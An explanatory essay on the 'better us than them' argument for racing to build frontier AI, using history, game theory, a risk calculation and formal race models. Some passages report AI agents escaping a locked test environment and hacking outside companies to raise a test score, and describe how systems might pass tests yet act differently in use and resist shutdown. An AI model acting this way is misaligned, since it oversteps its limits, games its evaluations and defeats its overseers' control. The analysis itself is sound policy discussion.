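# The "better us than them" argument for racing to build a dangerous technology

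## What the argument says and where it has been used

The "better us than them" argument for building a dangerous technology is that someone will build it anyway, so a responsible party should build it before a worse one does.

The argument's best-known use was for the atomic bomb, which refugee physicists urged Britain and the United States to develop because they feared Germany would have it first. In the late 1950s American politicians called for more missiles to close a supposed Soviet lead, and soon afterwards President Kennedy presented the Moon landing as a race the United States had to win. Suspicions about the enemy's work added to support for biological weapons programmes on both sides of the Cold War. In May 2015 Sam Altman, later a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk that there was almost certainly no way to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be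 "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). American officials now name China as the rival. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The argument treats a technology's danger as a reason to build it quickly rather than leave it alone, because a more dangerous technology would do more harm in the wrong hands. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, described in Time in 2023 the worry that if "we" do not sprint forward, "someone less responsible will". Grace added that "we" usually means researchers in the West, or even the staff of one laboratory.

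### Commercial rivalry and inevitability

Anyone who uses the "better us than them" argument claims that the public would suffer if a competitor built the technology first, and asks other people to accept a risk to avoid a greater one. Companies also race for ordinary reasons, without making this claim. A carmaker may hurry a new model to market simply to win sales.

The argument does not fit most technologies. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked who had won the races for electricity, the car and the computer. Some inventors became rich, but the balance of power between countries hardly moved, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or does not. Alexander thought AI was closer to the stealth bomber, where a country that is behind has somewhat worse planes. He made an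 exception for AI systems that began to improve themselves at runaway speed, which looked remote when he wrote, before GPT-5 existed, but is less remote now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, reports that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI.

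In practice, companies' commercial and safety motives mix. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei warned of a race to the bottom. A company can want the profits and sincerely believe that it is the safer builder, but that belief is convenient for it, so its use of the argument is poor evidence that the argument is sound.

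A bare claim of inevitability is an even weaker argument. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Even if that is right, it gives nobody a reason to take part. Someone who is certain that loggers will clear a forest has no reason to join them without also believing that their own felling would leave the forest in a better state. Altman's message to Musk claims both that AI will happen anyway and that it matters who does it first, and his argument depends on the second claim. Something inevitable can also be delayed, so Amodei did not contradict himself by calling the passage inevitable in January 2026 and, by September, asking the industry to slow down. Karpf rejects the claim of inevitability altogether, arguing that regulation decides which uses of a technology are profitable.

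### Frontier companies and the loss of control

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Training means adjusting a very large program using huge quantities of data until it performs well, and few companies can afford it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are among them. Fortune (2026) noted how unusual it was for staff of these fierce competitors to sign a common statement that summer. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of frontier models, uses revenue as a rough dividing line, exempting companies that bring in less than $500 million a year, according to Amodei's statement on American AI leadership. Several of these companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people, and they expect it to be followed by superintelligence, which would far exceed human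 ability.

Losing control of an AI system means being unable to direct or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, to which more than 100 experts contributed, covers such scenarios. According to Inside Privacy, they could happen if systems learned to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that regaining control could be expensive or even impossible. Nothing on that scale has happened, but OpenAI disclosed a small example in July 2026, when it said that its AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents did it to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

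Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses a chess analogy that helps explain why people who build such systems might expect worse. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's, and people supervising an AI more capable than themselves would be in the novice's position. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give the rest of the reasoning in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Developers train a system by rewarding what it does, and many different goals can lead to the same rewarded behaviour, so a system may do well in every test and act quite differently once it is in use. Whatever its goal, having more resources and not being switched off would help the system reach it. The system could harm people without any malice, simply because they were in the way. Making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend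 is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it for superintelligence.

Estimates of the danger are personal judgements and vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, Axios reported. In Grace's 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Rendall and colleagues say that none of these scenarios is inevitable. Still, even a modest probability matters for the "better us than them" argument. A careful owner can keep a bomb in a bunker, but if the owner cannot control an AI system, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", as Grace puts it, and the system is no safer than a rival's.

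### Four versions of the argument

People who say "better us than them" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

Some mean that their side must be first because the first party to have the technology would gain enough power to decide what happens next. Mateusz, a writer on AI risk, describes a belief that this party would become the main arbiter of the future. Two critics, Katzke and Futerman (2024), set out what this would require in *The Manhattan Trap*. Superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep pace with a gradual one, and it would have to disable the other side's nuclear deterrent. The winner would also have to remain in control of what it had built. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that any such finish line exists, because knowledge about AI spreads so quickly that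 the leader's progress helps its competitors advance too.

In one variant of the argument, the leader uses its lead as time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States build up a lead over China and then "cash in" part of it for this purpose. Amodei similarly told ChinaTalk that America should stay ahead both because authoritarian governments would use powerful AI badly and because without a lead there is a racing dynamic. Using a lead this way works only if the leader knows when to slow down and is willing to do so with a rival close behind. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has said it is pursuing global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment.

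Others want a counterweight, so that no single party dominates. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, Musk feared that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would win with what he called a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In another, quoted by Fortune (2024), he argued that only his car company, Tesla, could hope to make OpenAI "a counterweight to Google", and put the chance barely above zero. In July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta offered a newer version of the argument, presenting widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026)). A counterweight does not need to come first, but it is useful only if the winner does not take everything. The benefit of dividing power must also outweigh the added danger of accidents from another developer, which is hard to believe of a technology that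 a single careless developer could lose control of.

A third group wants to be at the front to influence the others. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some safety problems may appear only in systems near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers far behind the frontier cannot study what matters. Amodei adds a commercial aim, a "race to the top" in which a careful company succeeds and its competitors have to match its safety. This strategy requires only a place among the leaders, but it works only if competitors copy the company's caution as well as its capabilities, and if the company's research does more to make the field safer than its entry does to speed the field up. Anthropic acknowledged the second difficulty from the start, writing that it had to avoid hastening the deployment of dangerous technologies while keeping its research close to the frontier.

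The oldest of the four is deterrence, which means having the weapon so that nobody dares to use theirs. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Britain, explained how to make a uranium bomb and warned that no shelter would protect against it. They wrote that the best reply to a German bomb would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They had no information that Germany was working on one, but they wanted production to start at once, even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb, because waiting for news of a German bomb would mean starting too late. Deterrence requires a rival who fears retaliation, a weapon that survives the rival's first strike, and owners who leave the weapon unused. The United States did not leave it unused in 1945, when it dropped its bombs on Japan, which had no such bomb.

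Katzke and Futerman point out that if a rival can still deter the winner after superintelligence arrives, then superintelligence never gave the winner a decisive advantage. Deterrence is also hard to apply to the loss of control, because a threat of retaliation may restrain a government but does not prevent its engineers from making a mistake.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Whether rivals can stop racing depends on what each would do if it were sure that the other had stopped. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has two standard cases, which a seated concert can illustrate. In a prisoner's dilemma, each member of the audience gets a better view by standing, whatever the rest do, and cares more about the view than about tired legs. Everyone stands and nobody sees any better, though all would have preferred that everyone stay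 seated. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, people are happy to stay seated as long as those in front do, but will stand if someone blocks their view. Everyone may still end up standing, but they may equally well all stay seated, and then nobody wants to get up.

The two crowds look alike from the stage but need different remedies. In the assurance game, asking people to sit can work if they believe the others will sit too. In the prisoner's dilemma, it fails even then, because each person gains by standing up again. Only a penalty or some other change to the payoff from standing will keep them seated.

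Press accounts tend to call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. Axios did so in July 2026, reasoning that everyone might be safer if all slowed down together, but that any company or country that slowed alone would risk defeat. That description also fits an assurance game, in which a company would stop racing if its competitors had verifiably stopped, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would continue. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, reported by Fortune, asking the US government to help build the means of slowing down if that became necessary. Their request suggests that many of them see an assurance game, although they do not decide what their companies or China will do.

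Katzke and Futerman argue that the race for superintelligence is an assurance game between governments, too. If racing risks war and the loss of control, a state that puts its survival first should prefer mutual restraint and would race only because it expected the other to, so imperfect checks on compliance could be good enough. Their conclusion depends on how governments judge the danger, however. A government that thought the loss of control unlikely and the prize enormous would be in a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this dependence with two states. When the states are almost level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. As the feared cost of losing control rises, the contest can turn into an assurance game, and beyond a certain point each state would pause whatever the other did. Roussel and colleagues also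 find an intermediate case in which the leader prefers to pause but the state behind it sees a chance to overtake. They judge the room for a mutual pause to be limited at present, though growing.

The least discussed possibility is that racing is a mistake even for a party whose rival keeps racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI developers to cities that are each hauling a wooden horse through their own gates, afraid that an enemy will get the treasure first, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities are all hurrying, but whether that is in their interest depends on what is inside the horses.

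## The five premises and the calculation behind them

Whether joining a race is wise or a blunder depends on several claims that people who say "better us than them" usually run together. There are five, and in each of them "we" means whichever party is deciding whether to build:

1. A rival is able and willing to build the technology soon.
2. Being first brings a large and lasting advantage.
3. The rival would go on even if we held back.
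4. Our joining makes a good outcome likelier by more than the added haste makes a bad one.
5. We would handle the technology better than the rival, and would go on doing so.

If any one of these premises is false, the conclusion no longer follows, though we may have some other reason to build. If no rival is able and willing to build the technology, we would create the danger ourselves. If being first brought no lasting advantage, we could let the rival go ahead and catch up later at our own pace, as most countries did with the car. If the rival would stop when we did, stopping would end both programmes. If haste adds more danger than having the technology in better hands removes, our joining the race makes the world less safe, however good our intentions. And if we are no more careful than the rival, nobody else has a reason to prefer that we build it first.

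The words "and would go on doing so" matter because a company can change owners or run short of money, and a government can lose an election, long after the technology is built. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence could itself undermine the liberal democracy that the United States would be racing to protect.

A party that just wants to be a counterweight or to influence the leaders needs only a weaker version of the second premise, but it still needs the other four in full.

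*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) divides the argument differently, listing four assumptions behind the view that a country should race: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it would allow a country to dominate all others, a country's security depends on who gains that power, and some other country is racing or probably will. The paper examines national self-interest, so it does not need the further assumption that one side's victory would be better for the world, which is required when the argument is made on everybody's behalf.

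Mateusz separates the claim that American dominance would be good from the claim that racing is the best way to secure American values once China has reacted. Mateusz finds that advocates usually debate the second claim and take the first for granted. Mateusz also warns that a country can finish a race stronger than its rival and still be worse off than if it had never raced, so the outcome of racing should be compared with the outcome of holding back.

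### The condition for joining

Simple algebra shows when the fourth premise holds. Suppose there is one rival, whoever finishes first determines the outcome, and everyone cares only about avoiding a disaster, such as losing control of the technology. Let R0 be the chance of disaster if the rival builds alone, without hurrying. If we join, both sides hurry, and the chance of disaster becomes R1 if the rival finishes first and U1 if we do. Let a be our chance of finishing first.

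If we hold back, the total risk is R0. If we join, it is a × U1 + (1 − a) × R1, which is our risk in the cases where we win plus the rival's in the cases where it wins. Joining lowers the total only if this sum is smaller than R0, and rearranging gives

a × (R1 − U1) > R1 − R0

The left side is the benefit of joining, which is the margin by which we are safer than the rival multiplied by a, our chance of winning. The right side is the harm, which is the extra danger from hurrying the rival. The harm isn't multiplied by a because our joining is certain to hurry the rival, while we only sometimes win in its place.

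Suppose, for illustration, that R0 is 20%, R1 is 26% and U1 is 14%. We are then 12 percentage points safer than the rival when both of us hurry, and haste adds 6 points to the rival's risk. If our chance of being first is 0.4, the total risk of joining is 0.4 × 14% + 0.6 × 26%, or 21.2%, which is higher than the 20% risk of leaving the rival alone. At 0.5 the total is 20%, so joining makes no difference, and at 0.6 it falls to 18.8%. In this example, a party whose risk is just over half its rival's raises the total risk by joining if its chance of winning is below 0.5.

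The condition also shows that being safer than the rival when both are racing isn't enough. Even if we were certain to win, joining would help only if U1 were below R0, which means we would have to be safer while racing than the rival would be without a race.

The margin R1 − U1 represents the fifth premise, that we would handle the technology better. R1 − R0 represents the added haste in the fourth premise, which asserts the whole inequality. Our chance of being first, a, is also part of the fourth premise, but it depends on the first premise too, because we are unlikely to win if a rival is nearly finished.

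The second premise has no symbol of its own. It enters the calculation as the assumption that whoever finishes first determines the outcome. If the loser instead goes on to finish its own version, and each version could independently cause a disaster, the world escapes only if both are safe. With the numbers above, the chance of disaster is then about 36%. In that case, our joining the race adds a second danger without removing the first, however careful we are. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post that models a race between two builders, also assumes that the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one. In reply to a reader, its author accepts that if a loser's AI could still cause a catastrophe, pausing might be the better choice whatever the other side did.

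Nobody has measured how much danger haste adds. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives an example with three competing companies. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. These figures are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. Three companies keeping to a common pace also differ from one rival working alone. But if haste added anywhere near this much danger, a company would have to be almost perfectly safe and almost sure of winning for its joining the race to do any good.

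### When the rival might not build at all

The calculation so far assumes that the rival will build. Let r be the chance that it would build if we held back. It covers both the first and third premises, since the rival must be able and willing to build and must go on without us.

If nobody builds, there is no disaster, so the risk of holding back is now r × R0. Suppose the rival is certain to join if we do. At a = 0.6, the risk of joining is still 18.8%, so joining lowers the risk only if r × 20% is greater than 18.8%, which requires r to be above 94%. Even a party that was certain to win the race would need r to be above 70%.

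This calculation may understate the case for joining, because a rival may decide whether to build regardless of what we do. If so, in the cases where the rival would have stayed out, we would be building alone and unhurried, at a risk of, say, 8%. Joining is then the better choice once r is above about 87%. That threshold is lower than before but still high, because we create a danger in every case where there would otherwise have been none.

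Someone who uses the argument therefore has to be very sure that the rival will build the technology anyway. On these numbers, Altman's "almost certainly", in his message to Musk, would have had to mean at least 94%, and to apply to the particular rival he had in mind. Musk seems to have been similarly confident. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen even without him. If he is right, r is close to 1, but his taking part could still make the outcome worse by hurrying everyone else.

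Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race, because they think no such opponent exists. Their payoff tables show how much depends on that assumption. In the first table, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and the other side gets 0. They then lower the payoff to 1 if both race, because of the dangers, and to 3 for a lone racer, because the winner may not dominate anyone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does.

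That is true only in a strict sense. With the final numbers, a country still never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if the opponent holds back, and if the opponent races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their case against racing therefore also depends on the claim that an opponent is less likely to race if we don't. They argue that a country that sees its opponent racing may conclude that it has to race too, and that a country that holds back can still use deterrence and offers of cooperation to stop the other from racing.

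### Two rivals who both think themselves safer

Because each party uses its own estimates in the calculation, sound reasoning can lead two parties into a race that neither should want.

Two companies might agree on everything except which of them is the careful one. Each estimates that, in a hurry, the other's risk would be 26% and its own 12%, a slightly larger gap than before, and each gives itself an even chance of winning. Each therefore calculates that joining would lower the total risk from 20% to 19%, so both join.

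If both companies are as careless as the other believes, the risk is 26% whoever wins, compared with 20% if either had stayed out of the race. If both are as careful as they believe they are, the risk is 12%, compared with about 6% for a single company building without hurry. Either way, the race adds about six percentage points of risk, even though each company entered it to make the world safer. When two companies are equally careful, the left side of the condition is zero, so even a high chance of winning can't offset the risk added by rushing.

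One of the two companies may be right about itself, but the mistaken one has done the same calculation and is just as sure. In Time, Grace described a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that the ice may break under a sprinter and then thinks, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob", and Bob can think the same.

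Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, argues more generally in an essay on principles for the race to AGI that simply choosing the action that seems to have the best consequences doesn't account for the ways one's picture of the world is wrong or one's thinking corrupt. The margin R1 − U1 is probably the quantity in the sum most vulnerable to these errors, because it is a party's opinion of itself.

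### What is missing from the sum

The calculation counts only disasters, but many people who make the argument about China worry about more than accidents. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules that govern it. On this view, a rival with perfect control of its AI could still do great harm with it.

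Even a modest fear of domination changes the result. Suppose a disaster counts as 100 units of harm and life under a rival's safe but dominant AI counts as 10, with the other invented numbers unchanged. At a = 0.4, where joining used to make things worse, the average harm is now 28 units if we hold back and 25.6 if we join. At a = 0.6, joining is better if the chance that the rival would build without us exceeds about 78%, down from 94%. Including this fear is the best repair available to the argument, and it explains why two people with the same view of accidents can disagree about racing. A Chinese official who dreads American dominance can add the same 10 units and also conclude that China should race.

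Fear of domination can justify racing against a country that is already racing, but not breaking a pause that the rival is keeping, so it supports less than people who invoke it often suppose. In the model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a country that breaks a mutual pause gains W if it wins safely and suffers a loss D if it loses control, which happens with probability q. It gains on average by breaking the pause only if (1 − q) × W is greater than q × D. The harm of losing to the rival is not part of this comparison, because a rival that is keeping to the pause isn't about to win. If D is nine times W, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when q is below 10% and an assurance game when it is above 10%.

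The calculation also leaves out the technology's benefits. AI that did what people intended might cure diseases and make everyone richer, and people would die waiting during each year of delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers the question from the standpoint of people alive now, warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. But the benefits belong on both sides of the comparison. If the rival would build the technology anyway, most of the cures would come anyway, and our joining could only help them arrive sooner or be shared better. The benefits favor joining most when r is low, because holding back might then mean that nobody gets the technology.

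Most real races have more than two competitors. Extra rivals make it more likely that somebody will build the technology. If each of five companies independently has a 50% chance of holding back, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 97%. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious party decides the outcome for everyone. This helps the argument for joining, because the party we would displace is likely to be reckless. But against five equally strong rivals, our chance of being first is only one in six, so a 12-point safety margin is worth just 2 points.

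Adding another company to a crowded field may not speed up the others much, but the total risk still rises with the number of companies in Gan's calibrated examples. Gan also finds that when one company slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only partway to that pace, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all. A company can fairly say that its own withdrawal would not end the race.

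Companies may even race to build a technology they would rather nobody built. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. It finds that above a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though each expects that reaching AGI will do the firm more harm than good. In the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the work (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

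Finally, a party can join the race slowly. Suppose that we did so, and that the rival's risk rose only to 22%, ours was 10%, and our chance of being first fell to 0.3. The total risk would be 18.4%, a little lower than if we raced at full speed with a 0.6 chance of being first. These numbers are invented, like the others, but they show that a party can do more good by going slowly even if it loses much of its chance of winning.

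*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from a pause to a full race, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. When the firms are level, both pause if their technology is not too far beyond what is safe, and both race if it is well beyond. If real companies behave this way, the chance to slow down can disappear as their technology outpaces safety research.

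Defenders of joining the race don't always rank it first, either. Scott Alexander has recently defended backing the less dangerous of two AI companies. Pace (2026) disagrees with him in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and quotes his ranking of the options, which puts a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause agreed among the companies most concerned about alignment second.

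A party can also make the rival safer without trying to beat it. In AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, Grace gives an invented example in which the rival puts everything into speed and gets half of the benefit of our safety work. Working only on safety would cut our chance of being first from 50% to zero, but it is still the best choice in the example because bringing the rival halfway to full safety is worth more than the lost chance of winning. In the calculation above, joining the race at a = 0.6 lowers the total risk from 20% to 18.8%, so a party that stayed out would do more good if its research cut the risk from the unhurried rival by more than 1.2 percentage points.

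## How racing reduces caution and can create the feared rival

The calculation above used invented values for the danger added by haste. In several models of races, this danger follows instead from what each competitor wants and what it knows about the others. These models assume the rivals are already racing. Political scientists use an older idea, the security dilemma, to explain how a race begins between parties who would rather not have one.

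Rendall and colleagues expect a race for superintelligence to leave less time to solve the alignment problem and to draw people and money away from safety research. They add that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Talk of a race can lower standards even if the race isn't real. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that the United States set limits on acceptable risk during its nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, and argues that people now use a supposed AI race with China to justify dropping such limits.

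### How competing teams choose their level of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, c, between 0 and an upper limit, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

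A team with a capability of 1.4 that chooses a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.5. It loses to a team with a capability of 1.1 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.6. The chance of disaster is then 50%, whereas it would have been 10% if the more careful team had won.

Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to another. If a team builds a successful AI, it gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − e. In a disaster, every team gets 0. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Someone who says "better us than them" is in effect claiming that enmity ought to be high. A team that believes this will take more risks to win, even if it is wrong about the rival.

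Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning is worth e × s more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so it gains d × e × s/µ. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it d/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

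s = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Either team would have chosen complete safety if working alone.

The limit µ represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, the teams' capabilities tend to be far apart, and recklessness seldom makes up the difference. At µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

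| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Higher enmity never makes the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

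Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms split a fixed pool of resources, they shift some of it from safety to speed. Devoting more resources to safety may not offset the risk from racing. In Gan's illustrative example, requiring every racing company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. A common limit on the pace of research would lower it much more.

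In all three columns of the table, the teams give up caution, but the most capable team still wins, as it would have if every team had chosen complete safety. The winner stays the same because the teams differ only in capability. A team that minded disaster more than the others would be more cautious and could lose to a weaker, more reckless team, which is the outcome that people who say "better us than them" fear.

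But joining the race can also make the careful team less careful. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to states and assumes that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do. In the extended model, a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocracy than it would against another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting. A government that expects to handle a technology better than its rival should therefore consider that it may become less careful under pressure from that rival.

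### Why knowing more can raise the risk

A team that knows nobody's capability can't tell whether it needs extra speed, but it can once it learns its own. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team's best safety level is half its capability (up to 1), so a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2 and a team with 1.6 chooses 0.8. Since the stronger team wins, a victory is very dangerous only if both teams are weak.

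When the teams know each other's capabilities too, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing a little under 0.2, and would prefer a nearly 20% chance of success to certain defeat. If the leader chose 0.3, the second team could overtake it only by giving up safety altogether, which would gain it nothing. So 0.3 is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken.

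Two strong teams with similar capabilities are more dangerous when each knows the other's capability. Suppose their capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.95, and the chance of disaster is 5%. If both capabilities are public, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.1 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is 90%. When the gap is large, public knowledge can lower the risk instead. With capabilities of 1.3 and 0.2, a leader that knew only its own capability would take a 35% risk, but one that knew both would choose complete safety.

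As skill matters more, races in which every team is weak become rarer much faster than close races do. With two teams, µ = 10 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is about 1% when capabilities are private and 10% when they are public. When enmity and µ are both low, public knowledge can be safer.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, and find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in a decisive race, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. In their main example, public and private knowledge are equally dangerous when a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. If luck matters more than that, public knowledge is safer. They expect races to become more decisive as the technology nears completion, so public knowledge that made a race safer early on could make it more dangerous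 later.

In these models, each side chooses its level of safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms respond to each other and finds that hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder. If a firm has promised to advance at half speed but can hide its progress for six months, it can race throughout that time and gain a lead equal to three months of progress at full speed before its rival reacts. The paper suggests placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to shorten this delay.

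The results differ because knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to hurry, while being able to see a rival speed up makes a promise to go slowly easier to keep. The same inspection may reveal both how close a rival is and whether it is speeding up, so whether openness helps depends on whether the rivals have agreed to hold back.

### When the side that is behind gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, shows that a race can be more dangerous when a leader faces a frustrated rival than when the two sides are level. In its model, two states learn about a risky technology and pass through three levels of knowledge. A state at the top level can use the technology safely. A state below that level can wait and learn more, or deploy a version now.

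The most powerful version that a state can build is also the one it understands least. A state at the middle level can choose a weaker version that it understands better, but a state at the bottom level has no safer version to choose. In one example, a state at the bottom level runs an 11% risk of disaster each time it uses a basic version, while a state at the middle level runs only a 1% risk with an equally powerful version. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing reduces a state's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

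The laggard takes more risk than the leader when enmity is high and the laggard's basic technology has a good chance of working. If the laggard waits, the leader will probably win, which the laggard badly wants to avoid. If the laggard catches up, it can compete using the safer version, so total risk falls. When enmity is moderate, or when the basic technology seldom works, the laggard waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. A laggard with almost no chance of winning gives up, and overall risk is then often at its lowest. The leader may also deploy a riskier version than it otherwise would, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

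These results complicate the plan to build a lead and then use the extra time to work on safety. A modest lead over a hostile and capable rival could make that rival gamble. A very large lead might discourage the gamble, but a country would have to hold a modest lead first. Stafford and colleagues consider helping the laggard catch up or the leader pull away, but suggest that reducing enmity may work better, because in their model it never raises the risk.

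They also find that safety research can backfire. In an example with low enmity, both states avoid the most dangerous deployments when these carry a risk above about 20%. Between 17% and 20%, both states deploy their most powerful versions if the laggard catches up. Below 17%, they do so either way. Research that lowered the risk of each deployment from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster, because both states would use versions they had avoided. Lowering the risk much further would make the race safer again. Grace's suggestion that a party can help by making its rival safer therefore works best if the improvement is large, or if the rival was going to deploy anyway.

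*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that even the prospect of an enormous shared catastrophe deters no one from racing, because staying out of the race would not protect them. Dziuda gave the same reason for firms. This reasoning holds only if a state's own caution makes no difference to the danger. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a winner that takes more precautions lowers the risk, so fear of disaster still restrains it.

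There is little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no difference between 60% and 90%. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

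Among the 338 participants, the clearest pattern was that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test these patterns. The experiment's setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, unlike a disaster that affects everyone.

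### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry about attack, so they gather power to protect themselves. Their neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first groups a new reason to worry, even if nobody wants conquest.

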